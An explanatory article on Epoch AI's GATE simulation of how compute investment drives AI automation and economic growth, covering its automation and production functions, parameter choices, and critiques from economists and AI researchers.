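# Epoch AI's GATE model of AI automation: its reception and critiques

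## What GATE is and who has criticized it

GATE, the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, is a computer simulation of how artificial intelligence could change the size of the world economy over the coming decades. It calculates, year by year, how spending on computing power affects the work AI systems can take over, and how that automation affects economic growth. Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute that studies the future of AI, released it in March 2025 with a technical paper and a website where visitors could change the assumptions and rerun the simulation.

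Epoch AI released GATE amid a long-running and rather stuck argument about how much AI will speed up economic growth. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, contrast the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to raise US output by less than 2% over ten years, with others who think AI could plausibly bring explosive growth, meaning growth in world output of more than 30% a year. World output, or gross world product (GWP), is the value of everything the world economy produces in a year, about $110 trillion at the model's starting point. It has lately grown by about 3% a year, a pace that doubles it in roughly 23 years, whereas 30% growth would double it in under three. Coey, in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes the disagreement largely to "weak links", the bottlenecks in production that economists regard as a serious constraint on growth.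 Epoch AI wrote in its launch post, *GATE* (2025), that it hoped making the assumptions behind such estimates explicit would lead to a more transparent debate.

According to Epoch AI's online documentation, Ege Erdil started the GATE project and built the early prototype, and Tamay Besiroglu coordinated the work. Andrei Potlogea refined the economics, Anson Ho helped set the parameter values, and Jaime Sevilla and Matthew Barnett also contributed. In the first episode of Epoch AI's podcast, *Epoch After Hours*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Sevilla discussed why they think economists underestimate the likelihood of explosive growth.

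The economist Ben Golub and the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, both from outside Epoch AI, had reviewed the model by the time it launched. Epoch AI published both reviews on its website, Greenblatt's under the title *Comments from Ryan*. Potlogea and Ho's essay on how to read the results followed in June 2025. *Epoch impact report 2025* called GATE the most complete macroeconomic model of AI automation that the institute knew of, and listed calibration against real-world data as work still to do. The interactive site, which the developers called a playground, has since become less prominent. The early documentation opened with it, but the current version introduces only the paper. Epoch AI has kept working on economics, and its 2026 research, collected under *Economic impact of AI*, includes measurements of how fast the price of a given level of AI performance is falling.

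### The loop and its three modules

In GATE, investment in AI buys more computation, which produces AI systems that can do more of the tasks people now do. Those systems increase output, and part of the increase funds further investment. The developers divide this feedback loop into compute, automation and production modules.

The compute module starts from FLOP, the unit researchers use for computing power. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer, and the totals are so large that researchers mostly discuss them in orders of magnitude, each a factor of ten. Because better algorithms get the same result from fewer operations, GATE uses effective compute, measured in eFLOP, which is physical computation multiplied by a factor for how efficient algorithms have become. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips supply twice the effective compute.

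Spending on chips, or on research into better chips or algorithms, can raise effective compute. A better chip design helps only chips that have yet to be made, while a better algorithm speeds up every chip already running. Both kinds of research yield less as ideas become harder to find and the technology nears its limits. Buying chips is limited by adjustment costs, the extra cost of expanding a stock of capital or chips quickly. An economy that tries to double its chips in a year pays far more per chip than one that expands slowly, because it has to build factories and order specialized machines in a hurry. Chips also wear out, and Epoch AI's default settings remove 30% of the stock each year.

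GATE's automation module divides effective compute between training, the computation that builds an AI model, and inference, the computation that runs it. A model needs to be trained only once, since the finished model can run in any number of copies, but every run uses inference compute. GATE represents all the work in the economy as a range of tasks, ordered from the easiest to automate to the hardest, and more training compute moves AI further along that range. The automation function is the rule that turns effective compute into the share of tasks AI can do. Below a certain threshold of compute, that share doesn't change. Above it, the share rises steadily with each order of magnitude until AI can do every task. The FLOP gap is the range of effective compute between the threshold and the point where AI can do every task. The transition is abrupt if the gap is narrow and can take many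 years if it is wide.

Inference compute supplies what the developers call digital workers. The number of digital workers on a task is the inference compute allocated to it divided by the amount an AI system needs to match one person at that task. Extra inference can also extend an AI system's abilities somewhat by letting it reason for longer. GATE does not include robots. Epoch AI acknowledged at the launch that software in GATE can replace people at every task, including physical ones, although in practice it would probably need robots and other equipment.

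The production module calculates world output from digital workers, human workers, and ordinary capital such as machines and buildings. How much a large increase in digital workers raises output depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When the elasticity is below 1, scarce tasks hold back output. For example, a hospital that learned to read scans a thousand times faster but had the same number of nurses would treat only somewhat more patients. Economists call this the Baumol effect, in which activities whose productivity rises slowly hold back total growth. In GATE, the substitution parameter ρ (rho) sets the elasticity. Its default is −0.65, equivalent to an elasticity of about 0.6, and lower values of ρ mean stronger bottlenecks.

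Total factor productivity, the part of output growth that more labor or capital does not explain, stays constant in GATE. AI therefore raises output by adding workers. These workers don't invent new drugs or cheaper ways to build houses, and technology outside AI does not improve.

In GATE, a social planner, an imagined single decision-maker, chooses how much of the whole economy's output to consume and how much to invest each year to maximize a typical household's lifetime welfare. In the default run, the planner also has perfect foresight: it knows the future path of technology with certainty. This makes it worthwhile to invest in full automation long before AI produces much of value. Real companies face competition and uncertainty, and the developers added optional settings for some of these frictions. One is the R&D wedge, which accounts for firms capturing only part of the benefit of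 their research. Another makes the planner unsure how far automation can go, and a third prevents people from moving out of automated tasks into other work. All three are off by default.

### What GATE took from earlier work

GATE's closest predecessor is a model by Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson (2023) modeled AI abilities as rising continuously with training compute and better algorithms, and estimated how quickly they would improve around and beyond the human level. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, summarizes his estimate as about three years from AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do all of them, with significantly superhuman AI within another year. Epoch AI coded Davidson's model, ran the simulations and built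 an interactive website for it, according to the institute's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*. GATE keeps Davidson's link between compute and ability, along with the FLOP gap.

GATE's treatment of work as a set of tasks comes from economics. *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* (Benzell and Fradkin, 2025) traces its way of combining tasks to Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, so part of the method that produces the model's huge growth rates comes from Acemoglu, one of the best-known skeptics about AI and growth. The planner comes from the textbook growth model with saving, in which a household weighs consumption now against investment that allows more consumption later.

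Readers of the model disagreed about which of its additions matter. Golub singled out the distinction between hardware improvements, which reach only new chips, and software improvements, which reach all chips. He knew of no earlier economic model that made this distinction. Benzell had not seen economists think hard about the split between training and inference before. Fradkin found that split interesting but would have dropped much of the engineering detail and let investment buy effective compute directly. Greenblatt thought GATE seemed better than earlier models at showing how AI automation earns money that then pays for more chip factories, although he had trouble working out quickly how it differed from Davidson's model. His point about investment is probably the most important, because the amount invested in AI in GATE is a choice that depends on what full automation would be worth,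 and the model's most startling results come from that choice.

### What the default run gives

With the default settings, world output grows by 23% in 2027, a rate at which it would double in a little over three years. Potlogea and Ho think the figure is extremely unlikely to be correct, and Benzell explained on the podcast why economists find it hard to believe. Output would have to rise by about that much on average in every sector, including the work of people who mine ore by hand in sub-Saharan Africa and millions of low-paid cleaners in India. Software is nowhere near automating most of this work.

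At the launch, Epoch AI reported that growth during the period of automation runs at 2 to 20 times the historical 3%, or very roughly 6% to 60% a year. Growth accelerates over about a decade, most sharply toward the end, when AI already does a large share of the work. Investment in computing power may exceed 10% of world output, about fifty times its level at the time of the launch, and most of this spending comes before AI earns much. The developers also found that the world economy could assemble enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades, even when they assumed modest returns to research on chips and algorithms. This last result depends heavily on GATE's assumption that every task becomes automatable once there is enough compute. Because of that assumption, the simulation can only estimate how soon full automation arrives, not test whether it is possible.

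### The critics, and who answered them

Golub, an economist at Northwestern University, was the most favorable reviewer. He recommended publication and thought the paper could appear in a general-interest economics journal. His main reservation was that GATE uses a single fixed number for how well human and AI work complement each other. An AI system that helps an experienced professional today may supervise or replace that professional later, and he suspected that many of GATE's qualitative predictions might not hold if the number could change.

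Benzell teaches at Chapman University and Fradkin at Boston University, and they host a podcast on the economics of AI. Both put the chance of growth above 20% in 2027 at about one in a thousand, and reading the paper hardly changed their estimates. Their main complaint is about the automation function, whose shape the developers assume with little evidence. Even the most pessimistic settings the website would accept produced growth of 10% a year within a few years. Benzell had given feedback on the model during its development, some of which the developers did not adopt.

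Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, finds very high growth plausible, provided that AI keeps improving and people keep control of it. But he objects that GATE leaves out regulatory, legal and social obstacles. Many doubters reject such forecasts because of these obstacles, so a model without them is of little use to those doubters.

Greenblatt criticized GATE from the other side. He works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, and has a background in AI forecasting but little in economics. After about three hours with the paper, he concluded that GATE rests on "fatal assumptions" that nearly ignore superhuman AI. Systems that think faster or better than any person might speed up research and chip production far beyond what the model's equations allow, and he could not find parameter adjustments that would compensate.

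Potlogea, a lecturer in economics at the University of Edinburgh, and Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, replied for the developers in an essay for Gradient Updates. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), that series gives the authors' own views and does not necessarily speak for the institute. They conceded several points, including that they could not fully explain why the model prescribes $25 trillion of AI investment in 2025, when actual spending is far lower. They still found a large acceleration of growth more plausible than they had before building GATE, and thought that confident skeptics and confident enthusiasts were both probably miscalibrated.

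One group of critics finds GATE far too aggressive and another finds it far too cautious. Potlogea and Ho count this among their reasons for giving the simulations some weight, but it is a weak reason on its own because the two groups are mostly criticizing different parts of the model. Economists doubt that automation could raise output so quickly or that anyone would invest so much, while Greenblatt's objection is about what happens once AI systems do the research that improves AI. Both could be right, in which case GATE gives too much growth in 2027 and too little progress later. The two groups also don't divide neatly by profession. Fradkin thought the 2027 figure was close to impossible, but he also complained that GATE was not optimistic enough in one respect, since a fully automated economy would surely invent something new.

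## From computing power to automated tasks

According to Epoch AI, the settings that matter most to GATE's results include the compute needed for full automation, the FLOP gap, and the returns to research on chips and algorithms. The first two are part of the model's automation function. The developers call the compute requirement highly uncertain and say they have only weak evidence for the value of the FLOP gap.

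### How the function works

Three numbers define the function. T is the effective compute needed to train AI that can do every task in the economy. Δ (delta) is the FLOP gap, counted in orders of magnitude, and f₀ is the share of tasks AI can already do when the simulation starts. For an AI system with effective compute C, Epoch AI calculates the share of tasks f like this, with logarithms to base 10:

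- f = f₀, when C is at or below T/10^Δ
- f = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × (log C − log T + Δ)/Δ, when C lies between T/10^Δ and T
- f = 1, when C is above T

The share of tasks automated, plotted against orders of magnitude of compute, starts flat at f₀, then rises in a straight line to 100% and stays there.

By default, T is 10^36.5 eFLOP, or roughly a 3 followed by 36 zeros. The largest training run at the start of the simulation is 5×10^25, Epoch AI's estimate for Google DeepMind's Gemini Ultra, which is 10.8 orders of magnitude below T. Users set the FLOP gap as a fraction of this distance. The default of 55% makes the gap 5.9 orders of magnitude wide, so new automation starts near 10^30.6 eFLOP. Above that point, each tenfold increase in effective compute lets AI do another 15% of all tasks.

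C includes more than training compute. An AI system that reasons for longer, or makes many attempts and keeps the best one, can make up for some missing training:

C = C_T × ι^(1/m)

Here C_T is the largest training run and ι (iota) is the factor by which inference can usefully increase. The exponent m is the number of orders of magnitude of inference that replace one order of magnitude of training. By default ι can reach 100,000 and m is 2, so a hundredfold increase in inference replaces a tenfold increase in training. The full bonus is worth 2.5 orders of magnitude, and it lowers the training run at which new automation starts from 10^30.6 to about 10^28.1. With the default settings, the rest of the ramp looks like this:

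| Share of tasks AI can do | Effective compute, with inference bonus | Training run needed | Multiple of the starting run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (new automation starts) | 10^30.6 | 10^28.1 | 230 |
| 25% | 10^31.5 | 10^29.0 | 2,200 |
| 50% | 10^33.2 | 10^30.7 | 100,000 |
| 90% | 10^35.8 | 10^33.3 | 44 million |
| 100% | 10^36.5 | 10^34.0 | 200 million |

The size of the bonus matters a great deal, but the case for it is loose. Epoch AI relied on a 2023 study by Villalobos and Atkinson, which found that two to six orders of magnitude more inference could make up for less training, depending on the task. Epoch AI took four orders of magnitude from the middle of that range, then added one more because companies can also train a model for longer so that it needs less computing power to run. Elsewhere in the GATE paper, Epoch AI writes that the whole range rarely exceeds a few orders of magnitude,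 and its worked example lets inference increase only a hundredfold. With that smaller figure, new automation would need a training run about 7,200 times the starting one instead of 230 times.

The extra inference also costs money. GATE sets a minimum amount of compute for one digital worker on each task, from 10^15 eFLOP a year for the easiest task to 10^24 for the hardest. The lower figure is based on software that reads about 20 printed characters a second. The upper one is based on an estimate of the human brain's computing power, which the developers raised by one to two orders of magnitude because the brain is so efficient. If a task calls for a training run ten times larger than any so far, AI can do it with 100 times the minimum compute, and at the limit of the bonus it needs 100,000 times the minimum. GATE starts with 10^28 eFLOP a year of inference compute. That would support about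 300 million digital workers on a task halfway along the scale, but only 10,000 on the hardest one, even if AI could already do it. In GATE, AI may therefore be able to do a task long before there is enough compute for it to do much of that work.

### How close real training runs are

Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4, at about 5×10^26 FLOP, as the largest known training run. That is ten times GATE's starting run, and the threshold for new automation is about 23 times Grok 4's run. Companies may have trained bigger models, because Epoch AI counts only publicly announced models whose training compute it can estimate.

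Better algorithms close part of the gap, since GATE measures effective compute relative to the algorithms of early 2025. Algorithms in GATE initially improve by 70% a year. At that pace, a training run of 4×10^27 FLOP at the end of 2026, eight times the size of Grok 4's, would reach the threshold. Actual progress may have been faster. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, cites Epoch AI data in which algorithms become three times as efficient every year. At that rate, a run of 1.3×10^27 FLOP, about two and a half times the size of Grok 4's, would be enough.

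Companies will soon have enough hardware to reach GATE's threshold. In *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) expects one Microsoft site in Wisconsin to be capable of more than 225 GPT-4-scale training runs every month by the end of 2027. GPT-4 took roughly 1 to 2×10^25 FLOP, so that site alone could reach the threshold in about two and a half to five months, even without better algorithms. It is unclear whether much new automation would begin at that point, because the threshold is close to a guess.

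### Where the numbers come from

The figure for full automation comes from a 2020 report by the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, which estimated how much computation it would take to train transformative AI. Cotra took a weighted average of several estimates based on biology. In one, AI needs about as much computation as the human brain, adjusted for how far ahead it has to plan. In another, it needs as much as all animal brains have performed over the course of evolution. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* points out that the most extreme estimates roughly cancel out, so an estimate based only on a human brain that plans hours or days ahead would give almost the same forecast. Epoch AI took 10^36.5 as its central value for AI that can do every task in the economy, which is arguably a higher bar than the one Cotra had in mind.

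Cotra's 2020 forecast centered on the 2050s for the arrival of such AI. By 2022 she had moved to 2040, and according to the post, she presumably now expects it even earlier. The post attributes most of the original error to algorithms, which improved by about 200% a year when Cotra had expected 30%. Effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year, compared with 3.6-fold in her forecast. This criticism applies mainly to her forecast of compute growth, which GATE replaces with its own calculation, and less to the number that GATE borrows.

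GATE may still repeat part of Cotra's mistake by assuming too slow a rate of algorithmic progress. Its starting rate of 70% a year means algorithms double in efficiency every 16 months, although Epoch AI cites research on language models that found a doubling every eight months. The developers chose the slower rate because they expected progress toward automating all tasks to lag behind progress on narrow benchmarks. Cotra had slowed her estimate for much the same reason.

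The developers set the FLOP gap at 55% so that automation would pick up when the largest training run reached about 10^30.5 FLOP. They expected training runs to reach that size after a decade of growth at current trends, an increase of about five orders of magnitude. They based this choice on some studies suggesting that recent AI systems can already automate tasks that older ones could not, and on others predicting that a lot of work could become automatable within a decade.

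This reasoning counts only training compute. GATE also adds the inference bonus, which supplies half of those five orders of magnitude on the first day of the simulation. On the developers' trend, AI would therefore start taking over new tasks in a little under five years, even if the planner spent no more than real companies do. The definition of the gap is also ambiguous. Epoch AI's written description starts the gap at the threshold, but its formula starts it at the point where AI can do 20% of tasks. If the formula is right, new automation begins near 10^29.8, and a training run 42 times as large as the starting one would be enough to reach that point.

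The last of the three numbers is the share of tasks that AI can do at the start, 10%, which Epoch AI justifies in two ways. First, the share of world output spent on computing rose from nothing to about 0.1% by the 2000s, and GATE's equations produce a share of that size when computers do about 10% of tasks. Second, Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that the task content of production changed by a net 10% or so between 1987 and 2017. The first justification covers all computing and the second covers automation by any technology, so neither measures what AI in particular can do. The online documentation gives a more practical reason for starting above zero, which is that inference compute would otherwise be worth nothing when the simulation starts.

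### Doubts about the shape, and about compute

In *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, Benzell called the 10% one of his favorite funny numbers in the paper and said he had no idea where it came from. An appendix does give a source, though probably not one that would satisfy him. His main complaint was about the function's assumed shape. He said the developers just like sigmoids, and he described the FLOP gap as the setting that determines where the curve bends.

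GATE's curve is a straight line in log compute between two flat stretches, not a sigmoid, which is an S-shaped curve that rises slowly, speeds up and then levels off gradually. The FLOP gap sets where the line begins and how steep it is. The difference from a sigmoid matters most near the top, where the last few tasks on a sigmoid would take more and more orders of magnitude of compute. In GATE, going from 90% to 100% of tasks takes only 4.6 times as much compute, the same multiple as any other tenth on the ramp.

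Correcting the description doesn't answer Benzell's complaint. A straight line means that tasks are spread evenly over the orders of magnitude between the threshold and full automation, and Epoch AI presents no data showing this. Epoch AI chose the line because it was easy to work with, and notes that the rest of the model would run with any other curve.

During the recording, Fradkin lowered the FLOP gap on the website from 55% to 40%, which moved the surge in growth from 2027 to 2028 and slightly delayed full automation. He found this suspicious because the results depend on a value that nobody knows. But his test also shows that changing this setting does little for a skeptic's case, since the lower gap delays the surge by only a year even though it makes the training run needed for new automation about 40 times larger.

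More fundamentally, Fradkin also doubted that having enough compute guarantees full automation, though he was willing to believe that the amounts in GATE are enough. Researchers might not have found the right algorithm or way to make AI reason, and finding it could take a long time. Benzell recalled putting the odds at about 50% that current designs can reach human-level AI without another major change of approach.

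Grok 4 gives this objection some support. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, xAI pretrained it on more data than any other model to date, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Some observers suspect that it lacks algorithmic improvements that other companies had made. GATE's developers could reply that effective compute already takes algorithms into account, so Grok 4 has less of it than its raw FLOP suggest. That is fair, but it makes a model's effective compute hard to estimate without first checking what the model can do, which is what the function is supposed to predict.

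Epoch AI concedes much of this. Some algorithmic advances reduce the computation needed for existing abilities, while others make new tasks possible, and a single number can't separate the two effects. AI might therefore reach important levels of automation earlier or later than it does in the model. The developers also cite work by Erdil, who started GATE, and Schneider-Joseph. It found that the time needed to move data between chips could severely limit training runs beyond about 10^28 to 10^31 FLOP. Full automation in GATE takes a training run of 10^34 eFLOP. By default, GATE limits algorithmic improvement to 10,000-fold, so the run would need at least 10^30 FLOP of physical computation, which falls inside that range.

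GATE also simplifies by adding up the world's training compute as if it all went into one endless training run. Epoch AI says this is clearly false but makes little difference, because training compute grows so fast that the newest additions always make up most of the total. Benzell objected that competing companies train similar models separately. He would divide the training figures by five, for the five leading labs, although he thought this might delay automation by only a year. On the ramp, dividing by five lowers the share of tasks automated by about 11 percentage points.

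### What one scale of difficulty leaves out

Tasks in GATE differ only in how much compute AI needs to do them. The same scale covers digging a ditch and writing a contract, and the developers don't say which task AI would automate first.

GATE's most obvious omission is physical work. Benzell assumed, for the sake of argument, that AI could take over about a quarter of the world's work without any new machines, roughly the share people can do remotely. If those are GATE's easiest tasks, AI finishes automating them about one order of magnitude past the threshold. The rest is work like mining, cleaning and building, which AI in GATE takes over with more computation alone. Benzell thought full automation would require replacing almost all of today's equipment with a different kind. Fradkin compared this with electric cars, which still haven't replaced the existing fleet, and thought building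 enough robots could be just as slow.

Epoch AI agrees that the distinction between mental and manual tasks is probably especially important, because AI has progressed more slowly in the physical world. It left the distinction out because including it would have required too much computation, and because nobody has good measurements of what physical tasks are worth or how robots would perform them. A user who doubts that robots will arrive can cap the share of tasks AI can ever do, for instance at 80%. The developers report that results up to the cap are similar as long as the cap is high enough. A cap at Benzell's figure of one quarter would be a much harsher test.

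GATE also doesn't model the supply of training data, so a company with enough chips and good enough algorithms can always train a better model. Epoch AI acknowledges that this could make automation arrive too early in the simulation, and cites projections that AI companies will exhaust the supply of public text. The shortage could be worst for tasks that depend on handling objects or running physical experiments, where every example costs money to collect. These tasks often need robots too, so the two omissions probably compound each other. The developers named data as one of their main directions for future work.

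GATE also fixes the order in which tasks are automated. In reality, AI companies choose what to train their systems to do, partly based on what is profitable. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) argues that the companies will improve coding faster than writing, because the United States has about 1.7 million software engineers with a median pay of $133,000, compared with about 350,000 writers at around $70,000. It's also easier to check whether code works than whether an article is good. The GATE paper acknowledges in a footnote that economic incentives can change when tasks are automated in the model, but not the order.

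Economists object most readily that firms adopt new technology slowly, and Epoch AI comes least close to answering this objection. Fradkin expected companies to spend years reorganizing their work before new technology raised output. Economists call this pattern the productivity J-curve, because firms first put money into things like better procedures, which the statistics don't include, and the gains appear later. He thought the changes companies are making now might show up in growth figures in five or ten years. In GATE, AI can start work on a task as soon as the compute is available. Adding many digital workers takes time and money only because chips do. The model leaves out the time needed to redesign offices, wait for regulators and persuade customers.

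The paper's limitations section doesn't list slow adoption as such. The closest it comes is a plan to include regulations that could keep AI out of certain occupations, such as lawyer and judge, and an acknowledgment that AI companies may delay or rush the release of new abilities. As a simple remedy, Benzell suggested a setting for how much government policy slows the conversion of compute into automation, which could represent licensing rules or safety checks. This would at least let users see how much the missing delays matter, though someone would still have to find a realistic value for the setting.

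### How much paid work AI can do

Since GATE came out, researchers have begun to measure directly how much real work AI can do. OpenAI's GDPval benchmark tests AI on realistic tasks that hundreds of experts helped write, drawn from a wide range of American jobs. Epoch AI reported in February 2026 that GPT-5.2 had matched industry experts on GDPval and that Claude Opus 4.6 probably did even better, but that the economic effects of AI remained muted. Epoch's explanation is that most real work lacks the tidy, self-contained form that benchmark tasks need for testers to grade them quickly.

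An Epoch AI researcher gave AI systems three tasks from his own job. One was to rebuild the GATE website from the paper and the original page. Claude Code soon produced a site that ran, but it left out features and its growth figures were far lower than the real model's. Another task was to copy a finished article into a newsletter, which he considered mostly tedious work. To his surprise, one system struggled even to copy and paste, while a second copied the main text but made up the footnotes. He expected AI to manage all three tasks by about 2029 but didn't expect to lose his job then, because he would move on to whatever AI could not yet do. For example, if AI started writing better podcast questions than his colleagues, they would still have to think of good follow-ups during the conversation.

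*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) comes closer to real work. It tested how often AI agents could complete freelance projects that clients had paid for at least as well as a human professional. The best agent at the time did so on 2.5% of the projects.

Such a score cannot be read as GATE's share of tasks, because the index covers only work that freelancers can do on a computer and send to a client, while GATE's tasks include everything people do for a living. Each project also combines many tasks, and an agent that gets nearly all of them right can still fail the project, so the score may understate the share of freelance tasks that agents can do. The score also does not measure whether clients would hire the agent, or whether there are enough chips to do the work on a large scale.

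If remote work makes up 25% of all work, using Benzell's figure, and AI could do 2.5% of remote work in October 2025, then AI could do about 0.6% of all work, far below the 10% that GATE counts as automated from the start. This is only an illustration, since freelance projects are not a fair sample of remote work. The two figures don't have to conflict, because GATE's initial 10% includes work that computers took over long ago, such as reading printed characters, while the index consists of projects that clients still paid people to do. Most of those projects would then lie outside the initial 10%, and a rising score on the index would suggest that AI had passed GATE's threshold.

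## How far unautomated tasks hold back output

GATE's automation module calculates the share of tasks that AI can do and the supply of digital workers to do them. How much this adds to world output depends mainly on the tasks that still need people. Potlogea and Ho's simulations led them to believe that economists overestimate how much the Baumol effect slows growth. Two Stanford economists, Jones and Tonetti (2026), reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Past Automation and Future A.I* with a model whose equations look much the same. The two pairs disagree somewhat about how much scarce tasks limit output, but much more about how fast automation will spread.

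### The production function

Epoch AI calculates world output Y like this:

- Y = A × E^(1−α−μ) × K^α × F^μ

E is effective labor, K is ordinary capital, and F is a resource in fixed supply, such as land. A is total factor productivity, which GATE holds constant. The exponents α and μ are the weights of capital and the fixed resource. By default, α is 0.35 and μ is zero, which leaves effective labor with an exponent of 0.65. Doubling effective labor alone therefore raises output by 57%.

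Effective labor combines all the tasks in the economy:

- E = (∫₀¹ Tᵢ^ρ di)^(1/ρ)
- Tᵢ = Lᵢ + Nᵢ for tasks that AI can do
- Tᵢ = Lᵢ for all other tasks

Here Tᵢ is the amount of task i done, Lᵢ is the number of people doing it and Nᵢ is the number of digital workers. People and digital workers are interchangeable within a task, so the bottlenecks come entirely from the substitution parameter ρ, which Epoch AI restricts to negative values. A large number raised to a negative power is close to zero, so a task that digital workers do in enormous quantities adds almost nothing to the integral, and the scarce tasks determine the result. If digital workers raise Tᵢ a thousandfold for half of all tasks, while the number of people on every other task stays the same, effective labor rises 2.86-fold at the default ρ of −0.65. With a millionfold increase, it rises 2.90-fold.

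### The most that partial automation can add

Before any automation, people spread evenly over all tasks, and effective labor equals the number of workers, L. If AI then does a share f of the tasks in unlimited quantity, those tasks drop out of the integral, leaving a share 1 − f with ℓ people on each task. The integral becomes (1 − f) × ℓ^ρ, so effective labor is limited to ℓ × (1 − f)^(1/ρ).

If people cannot leave the tasks that AI has taken over, ℓ is still L. If they can, the whole workforce crowds into the remaining tasks and ℓ rises to L/(1 − f). The ceiling on effective labor, as a multiple of its level without automation, is therefore:

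- (1 − f)^(1/ρ), if workers stay where they are
- (1 − f)^((1−ρ)/ρ), if workers move to the remaining tasks

The table gives this ceiling for GATE's default, for the lowest value of ρ that Epoch AI recommends, and for the elasticity of 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use.

| ρ (elasticity) | Workers | 30% of tasks automated | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.65 (0.6) | move | 2.5 | 5.8 | 21 | 350 |
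| −0.65 (0.6) | stay | 1.7 | 2.9 | 6.4 | 35 |
| −2.33 (0.3) | move | 1.7 | 2.7 | 5.6 | 27 |
| −2.33 (0.3) | stay | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| −5 (0.17) | move | 1.5 | 2.3 | 4.2 | 16 |
| −5 (0.17) | stay | 1.07 | 1.15 | 1.3 | 1.6 |

Whether workers can move matters at least as much as ρ. If ten tasks have ten workers each and AI takes over three tasks, moving the thirty displaced workers to the other seven gives each of those about fourteen. The scarcest task then has 43% more labor, so effective labor rises by at least 43%, even if ρ is so negative that tasks barely substitute for one another. If the thirty workers don't move, a ρ that low wipes out almost the whole gain.

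Output rises less than effective labor at first, because adding machines and buildings takes time. With ordinary capital unchanged, a 2.5-fold rise in effective labor raises output 1.8-fold. Epoch AI doesn't account for this delay in its own example, in which ρ is −0.5 and AI does a third of tasks in unlimited quantity. It reports a 2.25-fold increase in total output, but that is the maximum increase in effective labor when workers stay on their current tasks. Output would rise about 1.7-fold until capital expanded.

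### Why 30% automation can bring growth above 20%

Potlogea and Ho were surprised to find that, with the default settings, growth may exceed 20% a year when AI can do only 30% of tasks. Growth this fast doesn't necessarily mean the bottleneck is weak, because unautomated tasks limit the level of output, and growth also depends on how quickly output approaches that limit. A one-time gain of 50% adds about 22% a year to output if it takes two years, but only about 1% a year if it takes forty.

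The gain available in GATE is in fact smaller than the table suggests, because the simulation starts with 10% of tasks already automated. It also starts with enough inference compute for more than a trillion digital workers on that easiest tenth, compared with 3.6 billion people in the whole workforce. The economy has already had nearly all the benefit of automating those tasks. Going from 10% to 30% can raise effective labor by a further 89%, and output by 51% if ordinary capital doesn't change. Annual growth then depends on how long the change takes:

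| ρ | Workers | Total rise in output | Growth per year over 2 years | Over 5 years | Over 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.65 | move | 51% | 23% | 8.6% | 4.2% |
| −0.65 | stay | 29% | 13% | 5.2% | 2.5% |
| −5 | move | 22% | 10% | 4.0% | 2.0% |
| −5 | stay | 3.3% | 1.6% | 0.7% | 0.3% |

Stretching the change from two years to ten cuts growth from 23% to about 4%, while moving ρ from its default to the far end of its range cuts it only to 10%. The default run also has 23% growth in 2027, but the match is partly luck because the simulation adds new machines and buildings, which the table leaves out, and AI needs so much inference compute for newly automated tasks that the amount it can do is far from unlimited.

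Under the same formula, with the default settings and free movement of workers, annual growth is roughly 1.65 times the share of the remaining tasks that AI takes over that year, and somewhat more when that share is large. Because fewer tasks remain as automation proceeds, the same increase in the share of tasks automated brings faster growth later on. Going from 30% to 35% of tasks automated in a year raises output by 13%, while going from 70% to 75% raises it by 35%. This fits Potlogea and Ho's finding that growth above 30% typically requires AI to be able to do 50% to 70% of tasks.

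So the surprising result depends as much on the speed of automation as on weak bottlenecks. Someone who fully accepts GATE's production function but expects those 20 percentage points of automation to take a decade could forecast a boom that is strong but not unprecedented.

### Where the default ρ comes from

Epoch AI based ρ on a survey of published estimates. *The Elasticity of Substitution Between Capital and Labour in the US Economy* (Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke, 2020) pooled 2,419 estimates from 77 studies and found a long-run elasticity of 0.45 to 0.87 for the whole economy. Epoch AI converted both ends of this range into values of ρ and averaged them. The average is −0.69, not −0.65, but the difference hardly affects the results.

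The larger problem is that Knoblach and colleagues measured how easily capital substitutes for labor, as their survey's title indicates, whereas ρ describes how easily one task substitutes for another. Epoch AI cites no estimate of substitution between tasks.

Jones and Tonetti explain how the two quantities are related. When machines become cheaper, a firm can substitute between tasks or automate more of them. A warehouse with cheap conveyor belts, for example, might do more of the work that belts already handle and less of the work that people do, or it might use belts for jobs that porters used to do. Studies of capital and labor measure both responses together, so the elasticity between tasks should be lower than the one they report. On this reasoning, Epoch AI's range is an upper bound, and its default makes bottlenecks too weak.

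Even as a measure of substitution between capital and labor, the range may be too high. *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, by Gechert, Havranek and colleagues, collects 3,186 estimates from 121 studies, which average 0.9. They attribute the high average to publication bias, comparisons between countries, and studies that leave out firms' decisions about capital. Correcting for all three lowers the average to 0.3. Jones and Tonetti base their own value on this result. An elasticity of 0.3 corresponds to a ρ of −2.33, well within the range that GATE's users can choose.

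GATE's treatment of capital and labor also conflicts with the survey's findings. Its production function combines effective labor and ordinary capital in the Cobb–Douglas form, which fixes the elasticity of substitution between them at 1. Knoblach and colleagues reject that form throughout their analysis. If the elasticity were lower, a shortage of buildings and machines would hold back a suddenly enormous digital workforce more than it does in GATE. Epoch AI says it may add stronger complementarities between labor, capital and fixed resources in a later version.

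This evidence suggests that GATE's bottlenecks are too weak. How much that matters depends on whether workers can move to unautomated tasks. If they can, changing the elasticity from 0.6 to 0.3 lowers the ceiling at 30% automation from 2.5 to 1.7. This large reduction still leaves room for several years of extraordinary growth if automation is fast. If workers can't move, the same change lowers the ceiling from 1.7 to 1.2.

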